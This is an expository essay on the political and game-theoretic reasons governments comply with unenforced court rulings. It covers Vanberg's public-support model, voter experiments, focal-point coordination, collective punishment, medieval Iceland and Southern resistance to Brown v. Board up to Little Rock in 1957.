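The political scientist Georg Vanberg argues, in a passage quoted in Driscoll and Nelson's *The Costs of Court Curbing*, that policy makers respect courts because they would lose too much by attacking or ignoring them, not because they gain anything from respecting them. In his account, if enough citizens would withdraw their support from a government that mistreats the court, the government will decide that resistance is not worth the trouble.

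Vanberg's main case in *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* is the German Federal Constitutional Court. He recounts that the people who wrote constitutions after the Second World War wanted courts that could restrain legislative majorities. Konrad Adenauer, who became West Germany's first chancellor, told its constitutional convention that a parliamentary majority could also be a dictatorship. But such a court usually relies on the losing legislature to change the law, so it depends on the majority it is supposed to restrain.

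The core of Vanberg's reasoning fits into an inequality. A government obeys a ruling when

C < p × q × L

Here C is what the government loses by obeying, p is the chance that the public notices disobedience, q is the chance that the public sides with the court if it notices, and L is the political loss the government then suffers. The right-hand side is the expected loss from disobeying. The inequality simplifies Vanberg's model, which is a game in which the judges also anticipate what the government will do. It keeps only the government's half of that game.

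Suppose a government judges everything by how many seats it would win or lose at the next election. One court ruling strikes down a well-known tax, and another requires a change to an obscure pension formula. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Ruling | Cost of obeying (C) | Chance of notice (p) | Chance public sides with court (q) | Price (L) | Expected price (p × q × L) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
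| Well-known tax | 10 seats | 0.9 | 0.6 | 40 seats | 21.6 seats | Government obeys |
| Pension formula | 10 seats | 0.1 | 0.6 | 40 seats | 2.4 seats | Government disobeys |

The government would lose the same amount by obeying either ruling, and the public would be equally likely to support the court on both. The government obeys only the ruling that people would notice it disobeying. With these numbers, it obeys whenever the chance that people would notice is above 10 ÷ (0.6 × 40), or about 42%.

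Vanberg's prediction that evasion grows where the public cannot see it follows from this. The government disobeys a ruling when obeying would lose it more than p × q × L seats. As p, the chance that the public notices, falls, this threshold also falls, so the government disobeys more rulings. If the losses from obeying were spread evenly between 0 and 30 seats, the government would disobey 28% of the visible rulings and 92% of the obscure ones.

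A government can also make its disobedience harder to see. Suppose it responds to the tax ruling with a new law that abolishes the tax in name but brings most of it back under another heading. This saves 8 of the 10 seats it would lose by obeying, and it cuts the chance of being noticed from 90% to 25%. The expected loss for disobeying is now 0.25 × 0.6 × 40, or 6 seats, so the government ends up 2 seats better off than if it had obeyed. Open defiance would have left it more than 11 seats worse off. Evasion could therefore be common even in a country where the government almost never defies the courts openly.

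The inequality leaves out the possibility that voters reward defiance. If the government gains G seats when the public notices its defiance and takes its side, the expected loss becomes p × (q × L − (1 − q) × G). Let G be 20 seats. For the tax ruling, the expected loss is 0.9 × (24 − 8), or 14.4 seats, and the government still obeys. But if the ruling is unpopular and the chance that the public sides with the court is only 0.2, the expected loss is 0.9 × (8 − 16), or minus 7.2 seats. Defiance now gains seats, and it gains more the more widely people notice. With these numbers, publicity protects the court only if the chance of public support is above one in three. Krehbiel (2021) makes a similar formal argument that public awareness weakens an unpopular court because it puts electoral pressure on governments to ignore the court's rulings.

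The German court faced something like this in Bavaria after it ruled in 1995 that it was unconstitutional to require a crucifix in every classroom of the state's primary schools. The ruling was among the court's most visible, and many Bavarians were furious. The state passed a new law that kept the crucifixes on the walls and added a procedure for parents who objected.

Vanberg tested his theory on the German court with a statistical analysis of its decisions, case studies, and interviews with judges and legislators. He found that the judges' decisions depended heavily on the interests of the governing majority, public opinion, and how transparent the political environment was. This is evidence about what judges do, and only indirectly about whether governments obey. Judges who expect evasion where the public cannot see it will strike down fewer laws there, so much of the evasion Vanberg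 predicts will never happen. His finding suggests that judges act as if his theory were roughly right, but the influence of the majority's interests is also compatible with the realist view. The finding cannot show whether voters would punish a government that disobeyed.

### Whether voters punish their own side

Critics of the theory object that partisans will excuse their own side. A Republican may value the Supreme Court but value a Republican president more, since punishing him for defiance would help elect a Democrat.

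Driscoll and Nelson tested this in August 2021 on a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Each person read about a senator running for re-election. He either backed a plan to stop the Supreme Court from hearing cases on issues such as abortion and school prayer, opposed the plan, or only issued a statement honouring the Court. Some people learned that the senator belonged to their own party, some that he belonged to the other party, and some nothing about his party. The researchers combined several answers, including whether people approved of the senator and would vote for him, into a score from 0 to 1.

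When people did not know the senator's party, a senator who backed the plan scored 0.14 lower than one who opposed it and 0.19 lower than one who honoured the Court. Both effects are moderate, at roughly half a standard deviation. Attacking the Court lowered a senator's score by about the same amount whether he was from a person's own party or the other one. But a senator from a person's own party who attacked the Court still scored 0.42 on average, compared with 0.19 for one from the other party.

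The penalty also came only from the third of people who thought the Court most legitimate. Among the other two thirds, the attacker did not have measurably less support than a senator who defended the Court.

Driscoll and Nelson also asked people to divide $1,000 in campaign donations among the senator, his opponent and a Senate race in another state. When people did not know the senator's party, they gave him $132 less if he attacked the Court than if he defended it, and gave his opponent $134 more. When he belonged to their own party, they gave him $104 less, but only $29 of that went to his opponent, and most of the rest went to the out-of-state race. Partisans were willing to withhold help from a senator of their own party who attacked the Court, but hardly willing to help defeat him. In an election, a supporter who stays home changes the margin by half as much as one who switches sides.

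In a second experiment, Driscoll and Nelson gave people more of the information that voters have in a real campaign, and a candidate's attack on the Court mattered less to them than the candidate's party or policy positions. Both experiments concern proposals to weaken a court, which Congress can sometimes do lawfully. Voters may judge open disobedience more harshly.

Montgomery and colleagues asked directly about disobedience in an online experiment with 810 Americans. Most participants read one of two mock newspaper articles. One described Supreme Court rulings against Democrats and reported that President Biden and Democratic governors would not respect rulings that conflicted with fundamental rights. The other described rulings against Republicans and attributed the same threat to Donald Trump, then a former president running again, and to Republican governors. A control group read about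 something unrelated. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to vote for a president who had ignored a Supreme Court decision.

| Article | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Democratic defeats and threats | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Republican defeats and threats | 2.8 | 3.4 |

After reading about their own side's defeats, both Democrats and Republicans became more willing to vote for a president who ignored the Court. Democrats became less willing after reading about Republican defeats, but the small change among Republicans who read about Democratic defeats could be due to chance. These results are a serious concern for anyone who relies on voters to protect courts. Yet even among those who read about their own side's defeats, the Republican average stayed below 4, the scale's midpoint, and the Democratic average was only just above it.

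The experiment probably overstates how easily a president could escape punishment. The articles used angry language and included no defense of the Court. They also combined the defeats, the criticism and the threat of disobedience, so the researchers could not tell which affected readers. The question did not name the president's party, and many readers presumably pictured the leader they had just read about.

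Europeans seem less forgiving, at least when choosing between reforms. Engst and Gschwend, in *Citizens' Commitment to Judicial Independence*, ran the same experiment in eight European Union countries and the United Kingdom. People preferred a neutral reform to any reform that limited judicial independence, and even government supporters tended to reject changes that would give their own side more power. But a supporter gives up nothing by rejecting a reform in a survey, whereas voting against the government may mean losing the policies they want.

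Kenyans reacted along partisan lines to two real rulings. In September 2017 the Supreme Court annulled the re-election of President Uhuru Kenyatta, and his allies attacked the judges, some of whom received death threats. The Court then upheld his victory in the repeat election, and the opposition condemned the decision. Bartels, Horowitz and Kramon (2021), who interviewed the same Kenyans more than once, found that people turned against the Court when it ruled against their side, and that a commitment to democratic principles did not soften the reaction. Even so, the losers' support for the Court remained moderately high, and both rulings took effect.

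Voters' reactions also depend on what they think of the judges. Driscoll, Krehbiel and Nelson (2025), in *The Efficacy of Judicial Review*, ran experiments in the United States, Germany, Hungary and Poland, several of them about government COVID-19 measures such as lockdowns. They found that a court could turn the public against a leader who broke constitutional limits only if people saw the court as independent. This makes sense if voters use rulings as information. Most people cannot tell whether a lockdown order is constitutional, so they can learn something from an independent court's verdict, but they learn very little from judges who seem to belong to one side. Krehbiel's separate study of more than 70 countries, as Montgomery and colleagues summarise it, found that voters were more likely to punish disobedient governments in countries with an established norm of respecting the courts.

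### What Americans said in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, judges in the United States were accusing the Trump administration of disobeying their orders. States United's *Americans Continue to Agree* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,537 adults from May 2026. About seven in ten agreed that Trump should respect court rulings that found his administration's actions illegal or unconstitutional, including 52% who strongly agreed. Agreement was about 90% among Democrats, 64% among independents and 55% among Republicans. Only 15% of Republicans disagreed, down 8 percentage points from June 2025, although the margin of error for a single party is wider than the 2.9 points for the whole sample.

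The Supreme Court did better than courts in general. In a June 2025 States United survey of 1,515 adults, nearly 80% agreed that Trump should respect the Court's rulings, including 68% of Republicans. Polls at least 18 months earlier had found the Court's job approval close to its record low. Together, these results fit the distinction between disliking a court's work and denying its right to decide.

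People answer questions about obeying courts differently when obedience would mean losing a policy they want. Andrew O'Donohue (2025), in *Public Opinion Won’t Protect the Courts*, compares two survey results. When asked in general terms, 82% of American adults said the president should obey federal court rulings even if he disagreed with them. Yet 40% of adults, and 76% of Republicans, agreed that "Trump should keep deporting people despite a court order to stop". If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them held both opinions, since the figures add up to 122%.

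Reminders of principle may not help. In an earlier poll, *Americans Agree*, States United told some people that checks and balances exist to stop any branch of government from becoming too powerful. Those people were no more likely than the others to say that Trump should respect court rulings. Nearly a quarter of Republicans neither agreed nor disagreed, and States United suggests that their answer may depend on the case and on what leaders say about it.

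### What the public must be able to do

O'Donohue thinks leaders exploit this gap between principle and policy. In what he calls "court-baiting", a leader adopts a popular policy that is probably illegal, waits for the courts to block it, and denounces the judges for obstructing the people's will. His examples include Mexico, where President López Obrador attacked the Supreme Court for blocking military control of the National Guard. In terms of the inequality, the leader picks disputes in which the public is unlikely to side with the court and draws public attention to them.

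El Salvador shows that abstract support for a court may do little to protect it. In 2018, 83% of Salvadorans said that a president would not be justified in dissolving the highest court, even in very difficult times. In 2021, President Nayib Bukele removed every judge on the Constitutional Court, and more than 70% supported him.

The theory therefore holds only if the public can see defiance, cares about it more than about what the government offers, and can punish the government for it. Elections give the public that power only if they are free and include an opponent whom disappointed supporters could bear to vote for. They are a weaker threat to a president who cannot run again.

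Voters can also punish a government in other ways. In 2023 the Israeli government announced sweeping changes to reduce the power of the courts. Trade unions, technology executives and law firms joined months of protest, and military reservists threatened not to serve. According to O'Donohue, the protests did not change Prime Minister Netanyahu's mind, but they led his defence minister to call publicly for a halt. They also strengthened the Supreme Court's position when it later struck down one of the new laws. O'Donohue concludes that organised action protects courts and public opinion alone does not. His evidence fits Vanberg's reasoning better than this conclusion suggests, because the protesters acted out of a belief that the courts were worth defending, and they made it more damaging for the government to continue. The reservists also threatened to withhold some of the force that a government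 would need to defy a court.

Such action has to be collective, because one reservist who stays at home or one voter who changes sides makes no difference. Driscoll and Nelson point out that voters can remove a leader only if enough of them switch to the same challenger. They may all dislike what the government has done and still not act, because each doubts that the others will. A public ruling may help by giving them a focal point.

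## The view that rulings work by coordinating the strong

A public ruling can change what powerful parties do by changing what each expects the others to do, even if none of them respects the court and nobody will enforce the judgment. The economist Thomas Schelling, who introduced the idea of focal points in 1960, imagined a broken traffic light at a busy crossroads and a bystander who starts directing the cars. The bystander has no badge and cannot fine anyone. But when he stops one driver and waves another on, the first driver has good reason to wait, because she knows the other saw the same signal and will probably go.

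This explanation applies only to conflicts in which each side wants to win but both dread an open clash. It doesn't require an armed backer or a public that believes in the court, though it is compatible with both.

### A dispute that neither side wants to fight over

Game theorists call this kind of conflict hawk/dove, or chicken. Two parties, A and B, claim the same thing. Each must decide whether to insist or yield without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below come from *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, a 2003 working paper by McAdams and Nadler, two American law professors. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

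| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| A insists | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

A does better by insisting if it expects B to yield (2 rather than 1), and by yielding if it expects B to insist (0 rather than −1). So there are two stable outcomes, one where A wins and one where B wins, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one over the other.

Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B will insist. Yielding then gives A an average payoff of 1 − q, and insisting gives it 2(1 − q) − q, or 2 − 3q. Yielding is better whenever q is above one half.

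Without guidance, each side might insist half the time. They would then fight in a quarter of their disputes, and each would earn 0.5 on average. Suppose a third party announces that B should win, and A comes to think B is 80% likely to insist. For A, yielding is now worth 0.2 and insisting −0.4, so A yields. If B thinks A is 80% likely to yield, insisting is worth 1.4 to B and yielding only 0.8, so B insists, and both sides' expectations turn out to be right.

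The third party has not changed the payoffs by rewarding or punishing anyone. A may resent the result, since it gets 0 instead of the 0.5 it could expect when neither side knew who would give way. But A cannot restore that uncertainty by ignoring the announcement, because as long as B expects to win, A's defiance only leads to a fight.

Both sides also have reason to want such a referee before they know whom it will favour. If both accepted the result of a coin toss in every dispute, each would average 1, twice what it gets without the toss.

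The announcement must be public, because each side has to know the verdict and know that the other side knows it too. If a judge told only A that B should win, A would have no reason to expect B to insist.

### When an announcement changes nothing

Suppose A is so much stronger than B that a fight is worth 0.5 to A, while it still costs B 1. Whatever B does, A now does better by insisting. It gets 2 rather than 1 if B yields, and 0.5 rather than 0 if B insists. A ruling in B's favour does not change either comparison. B can work this out and yields, so A wins just as it would have without the ruling. Georgia was in much the same position towards the Cherokee in 1832.

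If a fight is worth f to A, A will yield only when it thinks the chance that B will insist is above 1 ÷ (1 − f).

| Value of a fight to A (f) | How likely B must be to insist before A yields |
|---|---|
| −9 | More than 10% |
| −4 | More than 20% |
| −1 | More than 50% |
| −0.25 | More than 80% |
| 0.5 | A never yields |

If a fight would be a catastrophe for A, even a referee with a poor record can get A to yield. If A would hardly mind a fight, the referee has to make A almost certain that B won't yield. If A would rather fight than yield, no announcement can change what A does.

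### Spinners, cats and contracts

This effect is hard to isolate in real courts because people who obey a ruling may also fear punishment or respect the judge. McAdams and Nadler (2005) therefore tested it without any law. They had students play hawk/dove, with the payoffs in the table above paid in dollars.

Each session had 10 to 14 students, who played about nine rounds, each against a different anonymous opponent. In some sessions, they received no message. In others, the experimenter spun a spinner in front of everyone before each round, and it pointed to one of the two stable outcomes. In the rest, a participant wrote the recommendation on a blackboard. That participant had either won a random draw or scored highest on a quiz about a recent election. The experimenters secretly told these participants what to recommend, so that their messages matched the spinner's. The experimenters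 also told the players that they could ignore the messages.

| Source of the recommendation | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| None (matches by chance) | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Randomly chosen participant | 74% |
| Quiz winner | 76% |

The spinner accounted for more than half of the largest effect, even though everyone could see that it was random. The quiz winner had a reliably larger influence than the spinner, but the randomly chosen participant's advantage over the spinner could be due to chance. The messages also worked about as well on players told to yield as on players told to insist, which matters because a court has to get the losing side to yield.

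The effect was still modest, and a real court with a similar record would look weak. If the two players in each pair chose independently, both would have followed the spinner in about 42% of their encounters and the quiz winner in about 58%, compared with 26% with no message.

The students also came to treat the recommendation as a standard of fairness. They always thought it fair for an opponent to yield, but thought it fair to insist only when that was the recommendation. If people who only need to coordinate start to feel that they owe each other compliance, some of a court's legitimacy may come from its usefulness as a focal point.

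McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, then reintroduced the law and compared two kinds of dispute to separate its focal effect from respect for it. In the first, each person's best choice depended on what the other would do. The second was a prisoner's dilemma, in which insisting was always the better choice for each person. Respect for the law should make people yield in both, but a focal point should matter only in the first, where they need to coordinate.

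McAdams and Nadler asked 361 adults to imagine adopting a kitten that a thief then stole and sold to an innocent buyer named Morgan. A neutral friend was looking after the cat and asked both claimants to write down whether they would insist or give in. In one version, if both insisted, the friend would send the cat to a distant shelter, which might destroy it. In the other, the cat would go to a responsible owner far away, and the researchers meant this to be better than giving it up to Morgan. Half of the participants learned that an old court case made Morgan the owner, while the rest learned that no court had ever decided the question. Everyone knew that neither the police nor the courts would get involved.

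The other study asked 92 law students to imagine negotiating a contract in which only the compensation for a breach remained open. Each side would put its final proposal in an envelope, and there would be no contract unless the proposals matched. Some students would be better off with any contract than with none, while the rest would be better off with no contract than with one on the other side's terms. Half of the students also learned that the law supplied the other side's preferred term by default, though the parties were free to choose another.

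| Dispute | Insisted, no legal rule | Insisted, rule favoured the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, coordination needed | 44% | 27% |
| Cat, insisting always pays | 66% | 64% |
| Contract, coordination needed | 72% | 42% |
| Contract, insisting always pays | 90% | 78% |

The legal rule reduced insistence by 17 percentage points in the cat dispute that required coordination and by 2 points in the one that did not, which leaves about 15 points for the focal effect. The same subtraction gives 18 points in the contract study. The 18-point difference is statistically significant, but the 15-point difference is not, so it could be due to chance.

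The legal rule did not work as a focal point for everyone in the cat study. Participants who said they had chosen what they thought was deserved ignored the rule almost completely, even when the cat might die. Governments and their supporters often see constitutional disputes in terms of what is deserved, too.

These studies matched two equals in a single imaginary dispute, so they are evidence only that the mechanism exists. McAdams and Nadler claim no more than that, and they think sanctions and legitimacy usually matter more. Nadler (2017) later put more weight on social context, arguing that people's motives for obeying the law depend partly on the groups they identify with.

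### Punishment by people who suffered no harm

In the hawk/dove game, each party holds back because it fears the other. But a merchant who cheats a customer, or a government that jails a critic, may have nothing to fear from the victim alone. The victim needs help from people who were not harmed and who may see little reason to make a sacrifice for someone else.

In *Collective Punishment* (2011), the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast ask how legal institutions can bring those people in when no central authority enforces the law. They use "collective punishment" to mean penalties that many parties impose voluntarily, such as a boycott.

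Their formal model has one seller and two buyers, who buy repeatedly and pay in advance. The seller sometimes gets a chance to cut costs, perhaps by changing the packaging or using a slower carrier. A late delivery may ruin one buyer, who keeps no stock, but hardly affect the other. Each buyer therefore has its own idea of what counts as wrongful, which nobody else can discover at a reasonable cost. Neither buyer cares what happens to the other.

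Suppose each of the two buyers pays 10 and a proper delivery costs the seller 6, so the seller earns 4 on each sale. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 6. If only the victim stays away in the next period, the seller loses 4 and still comes out ahead. If both buyers stay away, the seller loses 8, which is more than it saved by cheating, so the boycott works only if both join.

The buyers cannot base this boycott on their private judgments. The buyer who received good service cannot tell which deliveries the other considers wrongful, and the seller cannot avoid the penalty because it cannot predict which deliveries will trigger it.

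Hadfield and Weingast therefore add an institution with no enforcement powers. It publicly classifies deliveries as wrongful or not, and it explains enough for everyone to predict how it would classify a new one. Each buyer stays away from the seller for one period if the institution classifies a delivery to either buyer as wrongful. A seller who expects this avoids making such deliveries.

The institution's rulings let the buyers agree on what to punish, but a buyer who has received good service still has to give up a purchase when the seller cheats the other buyer. In the model, it does so to protect the arrangement. Each buyer privately estimates how often the rulings match its own idea of a wrong, and the arrangement is worth supporting only if they match often enough. The others cannot see this estimate, but they can see whether the buyer boycotts. If it keeps buying after a wrongful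 delivery, they conclude that it has given up on the rulings. They then stop expecting boycotts, and the seller can again cheat both buyers.

The size of that incentive depends on the future. Suppose a buyer pays 10 for goods worth 20 to it and, without boycotts, the seller would cheat it in one period out of ten. The buyer would earn 8 per period on average (0.9 × 20 − 10), so joining a boycott costs it 8. Rulings that always matched the buyer's own view would save it 2 per period on average, and rulings that matched its view a share r of the time would save it 2r.

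If the buyer values each period at 90% of the one before, all future periods together count nine times as much as the present one. It will join the boycott if 9 × 2r is more than 8, that is, if the rulings match its own view more than 44% of the time. If it values each period at only 80% of the one before, the future counts four times as much as the present. Even perfect rulings would then save it no more than the 8 it gives up, so it has no reason to join.

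### What the buyers need from the institution

Hadfield and Weingast use this incentive to explain several familiar features of law. Rulings must be general, because a buyer deciding whether to boycott today has to estimate how the institution would treat future problems, and verdicts without reasons would not be enough for that. Rulings must also be stable, because a buyer gives up a purchase now for protection later, and can't predict that protection from today's rulings if the institution keeps changing how it rules.

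The process must be open, so that buyers can explain circumstances the institution could not have known about. Otherwise its idea of a wrong may differ too much from theirs. The reasoning must also be impersonal, leading to the same answer whoever applies it. If the rulings depended on one judge's private opinions, the buyers and the seller could not predict them.

The rulings must also cover wrongs against both buyers, since an unprotected buyer would have no reason to boycott. But this requirement protects only people whose help the boycott needs. If a third buyer's absence would make no difference to the seller, the institution can ignore wrongs against that buyer and the arrangement still holds. Hadfield and Weingast give the example of two members of an elite and a peasant, and the Cherokee were roughly in the peasant's position.

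The result shows that self-interested buyers can keep a seller honest in this way without any central force, provided that the model's assumptions hold. It does not show how such an arrangement would start or how often one would arise. The buyers may also never begin to boycott, in which case neither has a reason to go first. Conditions in the model are also easier than they usually are in life, since everyone can see each delivery and predict its classification, and the seller cannot retaliate against buyers who stay away. If the buyers could read the rules differently, a failure to boycott might be an honest mistake, and they would find it harder to tell whether the arrangement had collapsed.

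Weingast had already applied similar reasoning to constitutions. Citizens who doubt that the others will act can restrain a government only if they agree on which breaches to resist, and a court's ruling can publicly identify such a breach. The voters in Vanberg's theory would then learn from a ruling that the government had broken the law, and each would also have a reason to expect the others to act.

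The same reasoning may help explain why soldiers obey a president. A soldier who refuses an order risks prison if he acts alone, but may risk very little if most of the army refuses too. Each soldier may obey largely because he expects the others to. A ruling that the order is unlawful could weaken that expectation, if soldiers hear of it and know that their comrades have too. On this account, the force that realists say a court's power rests on depends partly on coordination.

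### When strong parties have a use for a weak referee

For rulings to work this way, several parties must be of comparable strength, or must need each other's help to restrain the strongest. A party that can beat all the others together has no reason to yield. Conflict must also be so damaging that losing a dispute is better than fighting over it. The ruling must be public and clear, and it must not compete with a more obvious focal point. McAdams and Nadler warn that an established custom can defeat a new law because people still expect each other to follow the custom. Finally, people who punish wrongs against others need a future worth protecting, though two drivers deciding who goes first at a crossroads do not.

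Disputes between states sometimes meet these conditions, and AI systems far stronger than humans would be more likely to have a use for a human referee if their disputes met them too. None of the conditions requires the referee to be strong or wise, but this also makes a referee easy to replace. If a spinner can coordinate two players, the parties can switch referees whenever they agree on a new one. An established court is hard to replace mainly because everyone already looks to it, and a rival would have to win over many parties at once.

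### The merchant judges

The best-known example of a court that worked through other people's choices comes from medieval trade. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* describes the problem using two merchants from Shakespeare. If Antonio sells Bassanio inferior goods and leaves town, Bassanio can do very little, because the local authorities cannot reach Antonio.

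Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, argue that reputation can keep merchants honest even if any two of them rarely meet, as long as merchants know how the others have behaved. In a large community, keeping everyone informed about everyone else would be impractical, so the paper's solution is a judge who keeps records but has no power to collect a debt.

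Before making a deal, a merchant pays the judge a small fee to find out whether the other trader has an unpaid judgment against him. If the trader then cheats, the merchant can complain, and the judge may award damages. The trader can refuse to pay, but the judge records the refusal, and merchants who later ask about him will learn of it and won't deal with him honestly. He therefore pays as long as his future trade is worth more than the damages.

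The merchants also need a reason to keep paying for the judge's information. In the model, a merchant may bring a complaint only if he checked the record before trading. Checking therefore warns him about bad partners and preserves his right to damages. The judge needs to tell each merchant only about the person he is about to trade with.

This model assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as cheating. Hadfield and Weingast drop that assumption, so their institution has to define cheating as well as record who cheated.

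The history is less secure than the theory. Milgrom and colleagues set their account at the fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) describe these fairs as the centre of Europe's international trade for much of the thirteenth century. But Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015), which cites Edwards and Ogilvie among other historians, reports that the fairs had no private judges and relied on public institutions, including a dedicated public court. Kadens's *The Medieval Law Merchant* calls the wider story of a separate merchants' law a myth and argues that medieval traders had little need for such a law.

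The law merchant still has defenders. *One More Time With Feeling* disputes both the charge that it is a myth and the claim that private arbitration has always depended on the state. Whichever side is right, the model still shows how a judge without officers could work. But if public courts enforced contracts at the Champagne fairs, the fairs are not evidence that such a judge did work there.

### Iceland without an executive

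Medieval Iceland is a better historical example, and Hadfield and Weingast include it among their cases of legal order without a central enforcer. Norse settlers founded a general assembly, the Althing, around 930. They had no king, army or police. A few dozen chieftains controlled the assembly and appointed the judges. A lawspeaker recited a third of the law there each summer, so everyone who attended could learn the rules and knew that others had learned them too.

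A court could sentence a man to outlawry, but it had no officers to carry out the sentence, so the winning side had to do it. A lesser outlaw had to leave the country for three years. A full outlaw lost his property and all protection of the law. The judgment changed how everyone could treat him. Anyone could kill him without penalty, and sheltering him was an offence, so his friends had to decide whether to risk a lawsuit by helping him.

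The law also gave weaker people ways to find backing. A man too poor or frightened to pursue a claim could transfer it to someone stronger, who might prosecute for the money or the prestige. Every farmer had to follow a chieftain but could leave him for another. A chieftain who failed to protect his followers might therefore lose them, and no chieftain was strong enough to ignore all the others.

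This order was often violent. Chieftains brought armed followers to the assembly, and many disputes were settled privately because both sides feared what would happen if they pressed on. Much of the surviving evidence comes from sagas and law books written long after the events or customs they describe. Still, the courts functioned for roughly three centuries without an executive, and an outlaw's life was in danger.

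The balance of power among the chieftains did not last. They could inherit, buy or receive additional chieftaincies, and some grew rich on income from churches they controlled. By the early thirteenth century a handful of families held most of the chieftaincies, and some dominated whole regions. A farmer in such a region could no longer switch to a rival chieftain nearby. A court could easily outlaw the region's ruler, but enforcing the sentence would have taken an army. In hawk/dove terms, a powerful family could now expect to gain more from fighting than from yielding to a judgment.

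From about 1220 the leading families fought openly for control of Iceland, and a battle between them in 1238 involved well over two thousand men. King Hákon of Norway encouraged the conflict by recruiting chieftains into his service and using them against one another, so the concentration of power within Iceland was only one cause of the collapse. Between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted him as their king and agreed to pay him taxes, in return for peace and the right to keep their own laws.

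## School desegregation, 1954 to 1971: what ended the refusal

Unlike Iceland's chieftains, who had no government above them until they accepted a king, the southern US states were subject to a federal government. But for ten years after the Supreme Court declared their segregated schools unconstitutional, that government seldom enforced the ruling.

The Court issued that ruling, *Brown v. Board of Education*, on 17 May 1954. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia then required or allowed separate public schools for Black and white children. Below, "the South" means the eleven of those states that had belonged to the Confederacy, and "the border states" means the other six, such as Maryland and Missouri.

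The justices left the remedy for a second round of argument in 1955. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which had led the litigation, wanted immediate desegregation but would accept a firm deadline of September 1956. The southern states wanted no deadline. *Tilting at Windmills* (Rosenberg, 2006) reprints an exchange in which Chief Justice Earl Warren asked South Carolina's lawyer whether there would be an honest attempt to obey. The lawyer asked him to drop the word "honest" and said the state would not send white children to Black schools.

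In its *Brown II* decision, the Court sent the cases back to federal district judges and told them to admit Black pupils "with all deliberate speed", but set no date. The justices had just heard a state announce its refusal, so the vagueness looks like another case of judges avoiding an order they expected officials to ignore, though this time they held to the principle. Critics such as the law professor Charles Ogletree think the soft wording encouraged the resistance. Rosenberg thinks it made no difference, because too few people with political power wanted desegregation.

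### How the South refused

In 1956, 101 members of Congress signed the Southern Manifesto, which called *Brown* an exercise of "naked power" and promised to use all lawful means to reverse it. Two North Carolina congressmen who refused to sign lost their seats. These voters rewarded defiance, so in Vanberg's calculation, publicity made defiance more attractive to politicians.

By 1957, southern states had added at least 136 segregation laws and constitutional amendments. Ten years after *Brown*, Louisiana alone had enacted 131 measures on race and schools, according to a newspaper survey published in May 1964.

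Pupil-placement laws were among the most effective means of evasion because they looked neutral. They let officials assign each child individually, using criteria that did not mention race, such as academic preparation or the likely effect on other pupils. A Black family had to go through a series of administrative appeals before suing, and a victory might move only one child. In 1958 the Supreme Court let Alabama's version stand because nobody had yet proved that officials were using it to discriminate. Such evasion kept schools almost entirely segregated.

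Virginia went further and closed schools that faced desegregation. Prince Edward County, a defendant in one of the original *Brown* cases, closed all its public schools from 1959 to 1964, while white children attended private schools. Literary Hub's *How Delayed Desegregation Deprived Black Children of Their Right to Education* describes how Attorney General Robert Kennedy joined the litigation and argued that federal courts could make the county levy taxes for desegregated schools.

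Delay was a simpler way to resist. Two of the lawsuits decided in *Brown* were still going on in 1963, and a later case produced about thirty opinions and orders in seven years. Each district also required a separate lawsuit, and the people entitled to sue were Black parents, whom white employers could fire and white gangs could attack. In Mississippi alone, attackers carried out 35 shootings, 65 bombings and six murders against Black residents and civil rights workers in the summer of 1964. The South had well over a thousand school districts, but the NAACP had helped bring only 30 school cases by 1964, according to *From Brown to Busing* (Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, 2007).

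The border states received the same vague order as the South, but their officials generally favoured integration soon after *Brown*. In Washington, D.C., 97% of Black pupils attended school with white pupils by 1956–57, and the border states reached 50% in 1964–65. In the South the figure for 1963–64 was 1.2%, and it was below 0.5% outside Texas and Tennessee.

Rosenberg treats this contrast as evidence that politics decided the outcome. But the border states had also run segregated schools until the Court ruled, and most of their districts desegregated without soldiers or federal money to push them. The ruling alone seems to have moved many officials who had no strong wish to refuse. The explanations based on legitimacy and coordination would both predict this.

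### Little Rock, 1957

Arkansas seemed an unlikely place for a confrontation. According to DocsTeach, it was one of two southern states to announce within a week of the 1954 decision that they would start to comply. In May 1955 the Little Rock school board adopted a plan to desegregate its schools, beginning with the high school in September 1957 and finishing by 1963. The federal district court upheld the plan after opponents challenged it as too slow.

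Governor Orval Faubus, who faced an election, sent the Arkansas National Guard to Central High School, where guardsmen turned away nine Black students on 4 September. A federal judge then ordered him to stop interfering. According to a White House statement in The National Archives' *President Eisenhower issues a statement on Little Rock*, Faubus had withdrawn the Guard by 21 September, and the school board said it would go ahead with desegregation. Faubus had obeyed the order, but he left the students to face a mob with only local police to protect them.

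The nine students entered the school on Monday 23 September, but police took them out when the crowd became too threatening. President Dwight Eisenhower ordered the mob to disperse. In Eisenhower (1957), *Statement by the President Regarding Occurrences at Central High School*, he promised to carry out the court's orders with "whatever force may be necessary". The crowd came back the next morning. Eisenhower then took command of the Arkansas Guard and sent in paratroopers from the army's 101st Airborne Division, 1,200 of them according to Today in History's *Eisenhower Sends 101st Airborne to Little Rock*. On 25 September the paratroopers escorted the nine students inside, and nobody died.

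The guardsmen who had blocked the students three weeks earlier were now under orders to protect them, and they later took over from the paratroopers. Many of them probably disliked *Brown*, but they seem to have followed whoever was entitled to command them.

Eisenhower had given his reasons on television on the evening of 24 September, the day he sent the troops. In his *Radio and Television Address to the American People* (1957), he said that personal opinions of *Brown* had no bearing on enforcement. He argued that the president had an inescapable duty to support the federal courts when ordinary means failed, and that neglecting it would lead to anarchy. He added that the scenes in Little Rock were damaging American prestige, and even safety, while the country's Communist enemies gloated over them. He stressed that the troops were there only to stop interference with the court's orders,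 and that he would use such force only in extraordinary circumstances.

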